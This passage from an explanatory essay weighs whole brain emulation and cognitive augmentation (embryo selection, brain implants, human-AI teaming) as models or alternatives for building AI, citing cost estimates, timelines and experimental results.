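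The missing rules of learning matter more if the emulation combines data from many people. Schons expects the first human emulation to do this, because no one brain will supply enough data. Combining data may work for flies, whose brains are alike, but two people who both know what a dog is probably store that knowledge in different synapses, and averaging their wiring would lose it. A composite human brain might therefore have the layout of an adult's brain but almost nothing an adult has learned. It would have to be taught, and it would need those rules to learn.

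Someone could in principle emulate a newborn's brain and raise it. This would be the most literal version of Turing's child machine. The copy would start with everything evolution provides, whether or not anyone understood it. But a newborn's brain changes faster than an adult's, so emulating it depends even more on knowing how brains grow and learn. Copying an educated adult avoids this problem because the adult's brain has already developed, so a successful copy would not show that AI needs a childhood.

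### Running a copy or learning from it

An emulation could contribute to AI by doing intellectual work itself. This requires a very accurate copy of a whole human brain, but no explanation of how the brain works. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, the 20,000 GPUs in Schons's estimate would cost $40,000 an hour to produce the output of one person. They would draw about 14 megawatts at 700 watts each, compared with the brain's 20 watts. Human-scale emulation would need around 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, about 10,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for performing the brain's tasks, because an emulation has to reproduce the activity of cells as well as the results of that activity.

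Some supporters care more about such a copy's motives than its output, because they hope that an AI with a human architecture would share human values. Schons began working on emulation partly for this reason but is now less certain, given how quickly AI is advancing. The copy would also need to be accurate, since small errors could alter its judgement, just as alcohol and many drugs can alter a person's judgement with fairly small changes to brain chemistry.

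The alternative is to study brains for design principles that engineers can use in other machines. Schons compares this to searching plants for useful drugs. Part of a small brain may be enough to find such principles. The fly's eye, for example, feeds a repeating grid of nearly identical circuits, much like a convolutional network, and a ring of neurons tracks which way the fly is facing. Allen Institute scientists, who contributed to the 2025 report, hope that brain research will lead to AI that learns from less data and uses less energy. A fly needs only about 0.014 kilocalories in its lifetime, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for six seconds. Emulating its brain on a GPU loses that advantage, so engineers would have to find out how much of the saving comes from the design and how much from the cells.

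This second use is more relevant to whether AI should follow the human template. A researcher could find out which features of the brain are necessary for intelligence by removing them one at a time from an accurate emulation and seeing what it could still do. Observing people can't show this. Even a working emulation of a fish brain could show whether learning depends on chemical signals outside the synapses, but that result would apply to fish and wouldn't be direct evidence about reasoning or language.

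### Whether brain-inspired AI would come first

An old objection to the roadmap is that its final stage might never be needed. Before researchers can copy a whole human brain, they will have to model many of its parts, including the rules by which neurons learn. Engineers could use these partial models to build a somewhat brainlike AI without waiting to scan a brain. Bostrom raised this possibility himself in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Engineers could also leave out features that are inconvenient to reproduce, even important ones that an emulation would have to get right.

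The reply is that knowing the parts may not reveal the design. A person could copy every transistor of a chip and still be unable to write a better program for it. The worm gives this reply some support, since researchers have had its wiring map for decades and no important AI method has come from it. But none of the ideas that AI borrowed from brains, such as convolution, required a connectome. Because partial knowledge of the brain has been useful before, the objection is probably right that brain-inspired AI would come before a human emulation.

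Language models became highly capable by training on text, with only loose inspiration from the brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats emulation as a separate route to general AI, because it faces different obstacles and a slowdown in machine learning would not necessarily slow emulation. Emulation's milestones, such as scanning resolution, are also easier to measure than general intelligence. Emulation is therefore a reasonable long-term alternative if current methods stall, but a poor choice for anyone who wants results soon.

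Forecasts made in 2026 suggest that emulating a human brain will take decades. Schons thinks researchers could emulate a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. He is already assuming further savings, since his estimate of tens of billions is lower than the $100 billion he gives for a human wiring map alone. The Allen Institute also puts human emulation a few decades away.

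Eon is far more optimistic and plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The main US government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Unless Eon can produce a map much faster, it will have to guess the wiring, as Blue Brain did for its rat simulation.

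AI could shorten these timetables, and PATHFINDER already has. Schons doubts that AI will speed up every stage, because researchers still have to grow, preserve, stain and scan tissue, and chemistry limits how fast they can do this, however well an AI designs the experiments. On present evidence, human emulation will arrive too late to guide the design of the first highly capable AI systems, but emulations of flies and fish could come soon enough to suggest improvements to later ones.

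## Cognitive augmentation as a model for AI

Whole brain emulation would copy a working human mind into a computer. Cognitive augmentation leaves the mind where it is and adds to it. Someone who extends a mind doesn't need to know how all of it works, just as an optician can correct a person's sight without a complete theory of vision. (An emulation that programmers had sped up would also be an enhanced human mind, but they would have to copy a brain first.)

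Supporters of cognitive augmentation make two claims. The first is that augmentation is an alternative to building AI, because smarter people could solve the problems that developers want AI to solve. The second is that augmentation shows how to design AI, as a part that fits a human mind. Progress in genetics is relevant only to the first claim, while studies of people working with AI are relevant mostly to the second.

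### From Licklider's notebook to Engelbart's brick

In 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to record how he spent his working hours. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how noise affects the understanding of speech, but no two defined the noise level the same way. It took him several hours to convert the figures, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they involved.

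Licklider therefore proposed a partnership. People would set the goals ("at least in the early years"), suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer would search, calculate, plot and simulate between those decisions. His evidence came only from himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He supported augmentation as a design for the medium term, not as a permanent alternative to AI. He conceded that machines might eventually do most thinking alone, and thought the partnership might last 10 years or 500.

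In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) started from the observation that people are already augmented. He listed four means by which a culture extends what a person can do: artifacts, language, methods and training. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person using these means, now with a computer among the artifacts, rather than raise anyone's native intelligence. In his view, the amplified intelligence belonged to the system.

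Engelbart tested the idea in reverse by tying a pencil to a brick. People wrote more slowly and less precisely with it, and had to write larger if they hurried. He suggested that a civilisation with no better writing tool would have kept different records and attempted fewer long calculations, so its ideas would have developed differently too. The experiment supports only the claim about handwriting, but the rest is plausible because long calculations are hard to do without writing them down. In 1968, he demonstrated a computer system with a mouse, linked documents and shared editing, much of which is now common in offices.

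*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* applies this approach to machine learning. It objects that AI researchers usually try to hand a whole task to a machine, and proposes using AI to give people new ways of thinking about the task instead. One of its examples is a tool for designing typefaces. A neural network represents each typeface as a list of numbers, z. Subtracting the average list for ordinary typefaces from the average for bold ones gives a direction, b. The designer moves a slider, k, and the network draws the typeface for

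z + k · b.

The network lets the designer make any typeface bolder in one movement, which they could not do before. The designer still judges by eye whether the result looks good.

### The expected gain from choosing an embryo

Biological augmentation tries to raise the brain's own abilities, which tools leave largely unchanged. Its best-studied method is embryo selection. When a couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) has several embryos, a laboratory reads the DNA of each, and a computer adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants into a polygenic score. The couple then implants the embryo with the highest score.

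Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated what this could achieve. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) recounts the example. IQ has a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15 points across the population. Shulman and Bostrom assumed one of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. That figure follows if genes account for half of the variance in IQ and half of the genetic variance occurs within families, since 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5. The largest of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos gains

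1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points

over choosing one at random.

The calculation assumes a perfect reading of each embryo's genetic potential. A real score explains only a share, R², of the differences in IQ between people, and the expected gain becomes roughly

i(n) × 15 × √(R² / 2),

where i(n) is the average position of the best of n draws. Putting R² = 0.5 into this formula returns the original 11.5 points.

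Estimates of R² for existing scores vary widely. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cites a score that explains more than 12% of the variance. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique, puts the figure for existing polygenic scores for IQ at 4.9%. The table applies the formula to both figures.

| Embryos | Perfect prediction | R² = 12% | R² = 4.9% |
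|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before, so going from ten to a hundred less than doubles the gain. The figures may also be too high, because a score can predict differences between families better than differences between siblings. Some variants are more common in families that also provide more books or better schools, but a couple's embryos would all share those advantages.

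Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that this estimate was for five embryos, a realistic number, and that ten would give about three points. The result for any one child is also very uncertain. When Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families with grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven.

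Treatment reduces the gain further because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, a gain of about three points from ten embryos fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

Companies already sell the service. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for going much further, puts the gain from one company's tests at 3 to 7 points, depending mainly on the number of embryos. A gain of that size is possible if the score is near the better of the two estimates and works equally well within families. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* describes work by critics who found that selecting embryos against disease usually reduces the risk only slightly, and by a very uncertain amount.

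*Science fictions are outpacing science facts* calculates that selecting among ten embryos could raise IQ by at most about 6 points, and notes that one person's results can differ by 8 points between two sittings of an IQ test. Parents would therefore be unlikely to notice the difference in their own child, though an average gain of that size could still matter across a large population. A 2018 analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. A realistic gain from embryo selection is therefore about as large as the gain from a year of school, and it would take some 25 years before the child is old enough to apply it to research.

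### Many generations in a laboratory

A much larger effect would require selecting repeatedly. In iterated embryo selection, technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again. Each round would take months instead of the decades between human generations, because no embryo would need to be carried to birth until the final round.

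Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates how much intelligence would rise if laboratory selection raised the polygenic score by ten standard deviations. The expected gain in intelligence, in standard deviations, is the gain in the score multiplied by the correlation between the two. If the score explains 12% of the variance in intelligence, that correlation is √0.12, or about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. Intelligence would then rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 IQ points.

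The arithmetic assumes that variants which add a point or so among ordinary people will keep adding up far outside the range in which researchers measured them. Animal breeding suggests that they can, to some extent. A commercial broiler chicken from 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as one from a 1957 strain on the same feed. But fast-growing birds have also been prone to weak legs and failing hearts. Benson-Tilsen discusses a related constraint called Algernon's law, which says that if evolution could easily have made people cleverer and did not, the change probably reduced reproduction in some way. He replies that some of those drawbacks no longer matter, since a person with enough food can support a brain that uses more energy.

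Nobody can yet do this in humans. *Iterated embryo selection* identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main obstacle, and cites a forecast with a median date of 2033 for the first birth. A child born then would be 25 in 2058. Benson-Tilsen adds that for an embryo to develop healthily, the cells must carry the right chemical marks on their DNA, and that researchers do not fully understand these marks. In *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, he discusses several methods he considers plausible within two decades.

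Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait. Benson-Tilsen expects less from it, because many brain cells would not receive the edits and many of the relevant genes act mostly in childhood. His optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is two or three standard deviations, but no one has demonstrated any gain.

### Brain implants and their bandwidth

Brain–computer interfaces could also work on adults. In the most successful kind, surgeons place electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech or movement. The person tries to speak, a neural network converts the firing of nearby neurons into speech sounds, and a language model assembles the sounds into the most likely sentence.

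In 2025, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with paralysis from motor neurone disease had used such an implant at home for thousands of hours. He communicated at about 56 words a minute through 256 electrodes. English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. At five letters a word, his rate was

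56 × 5 × 1 / 60 ≈ 5 bits per second.

Ordinary conversation, at 150 words a minute, carries about 12 bits per second. In the same year, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that four people with severe paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. Implants for controlling a cursor reach similar rates. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 bits per second, while its own engineers reached about 10 with a mouse.

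These trials restored abilities that people had lost, and none tested whether an implant could raise anyone's ability above normal. The closest result to enhancement comes from a 2018 memory study, in which Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated the brains of epilepsy patients when the patients seemed likely to forget a word. The patients recalled about 15% more words. But epilepsy often impairs memory, so this improvement doesn't show that they remembered more than a healthy person would.

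A faster connection might not help a healthy person much either. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second in tasks from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, although their senses take in about a billion bits per second. If that is right, typing and speech are already nearly fast enough to convey what people think. Licklider drew the same contrast when he described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" with many internal channels active at once.

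A more basic difficulty, according to Benson-Tilsen, is that nobody knows which computations would be useful to neurons in the middle of a thought. Even a programmer who could exchange millions of signals with a brain would not know what the computer should do with them. He considers it more promising to connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, and let the neurons learn to use the link. He guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million connections, whereas current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Electrodes also tend to kill more neurons than they record. On this evidence, implants are a valuable treatment for paralysis but do not yet augment healthy people.

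### When a person and an AI system do better together

Working with an AI system requires neither surgery nor waiting for a child to grow up. Researchers can measure the benefit in two ways. The AI augments the person if the two score higher together than the person does alone. The pair outperforms both of its members only if their joint score is also higher than the AI's score alone.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were worse for decisions than for creating text or images, though only about a tenth of the measurements came from creative tasks.

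A person and an AI working together usually did well when the person was better at the task, and badly when the AI was. In one experiment, people identified birds from photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. A person who knows birds can tell when the AI's suggestion is wrong, while someone who can barely recognise a fake review overrules the AI in the wrong cases.

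More recent studies have tested language models. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) gave 776 employees of Procter & Gamble real product-development problems. Individuals with GPT-4 produced solutions as good as those of two-person teams without it. GPT-4 clearly augmented their work, but the study did not establish whether the model would have done as well alone.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how students perform after losing access to an AI tool. Nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4, and then took an exam without it. Students who used an ordinary chat version scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. A second version, which gave hints that teachers had prepared, raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly lower exam scores. The results fit Engelbart's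 distinction between the person and the system. The ordinary version made the student and tool together more capable but left the student less capable alone, and a change in design prevented most of the loss in exam performance.

### An AI designed as a partner

The pattern in these studies matters for design because a less accurate AI system can be the better partner if it flags its doubtful answers. Suppose one system is right in 90 cases out of 100 but gives no sign of which 10 it has wrong. A person who accepts all its answers will be right 90 times. A second system is right in only 80 cases, but it flags 25 as doubtful, including all 20 of its mistakes. If the person solves the flagged cases with 80% accuracy, the pair gets 75 + 20 = 95 right.

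So a developer who wants a good partner should train for *c*, the joint score, and not for *a* alone. Most training of leading models rewards a correct or well-liked answer, which is closer to *a*. The design claim is therefore an alternative to usual practice, and it gives developers a specific use for psychology. They need to know what people notice, what people can check and when people trust advice too readily, rather than how children grow up.

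But the benefit depends on what the person adds. If the person solves only 20% of the flagged cases, the pair in the example gets 80 right, and the first system alone does better. In chess, strong teams of people and programs could outplay a program alone in the years after a computer beat the world champion, but modern programs gain little or nothing from human advice.

Research in general has not reached that point. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, scientists still had to recognize that the AI agents' results were not good enough. Judging which results to believe is close to the work Licklider assigned to people. How long that division of labour lasts depends on how quickly models improve at judgement as well as problem-solving.

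### Augmentation instead of AI

The best argument for augmenting people rather than building AI is that an augmented person begins with ordinary human drives, so nobody has to work out how to program the social instincts that Byrnes thinks an AI would need before a good upbringing could help it. People also have long experience of judging one another's character and holding one another to account. Benson-Tilsen thinks that existing researchers cannot solve the philosophical problems of making AI safe in the time available, and he wants to create many people to solve them whose ability is seven standard deviations above average, a level found by his figures in about one person in a trillion.

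But intelligence does not make people kind, and a very clever person with ordinary ambition could do great harm. It is also uncertain whether such people would make AI safer. *New Paper*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, describes iterated embryo selection as perhaps the only biological method powerful enough to change the odds of safe AI, but reaches no conclusion on whether it would raise or lower them. Smarter people might be wiser about AI, but they might also build it sooner, since the work of making AI more capable is easier to divide among many researchers than the work of making it safe.

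The main argument on the other side is that AI can be improved faster than people can be enhanced. Leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to over 60% in six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. Developers can also copy a successful model onto thousands of machines in a day, whereas every enhanced child has to grow up and go to school separately. They can also keep adding memory and processors to a machine, without the limit that the skull places on a brain.

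Benson-Tilsen answers that there is probably enough time, and that delaying AI helps only if someone uses the delay to find a way out. A long international pause would strengthen his case. AI could also speed up research on stem cells and implants, but then augmentation would follow capable AI instead of replacing it.

Engineers would also learn little from biological augmentation about how to build a machine. Benson-Tilsen observes that geneticists can learn which genomes tend to produce cleverer brains without learning how those brains work, so they can use their knowledge to rank embryos but not to build a brain from scratch. Even with the genome of the most intelligent person alive, a developer would not know what learning algorithm to write.
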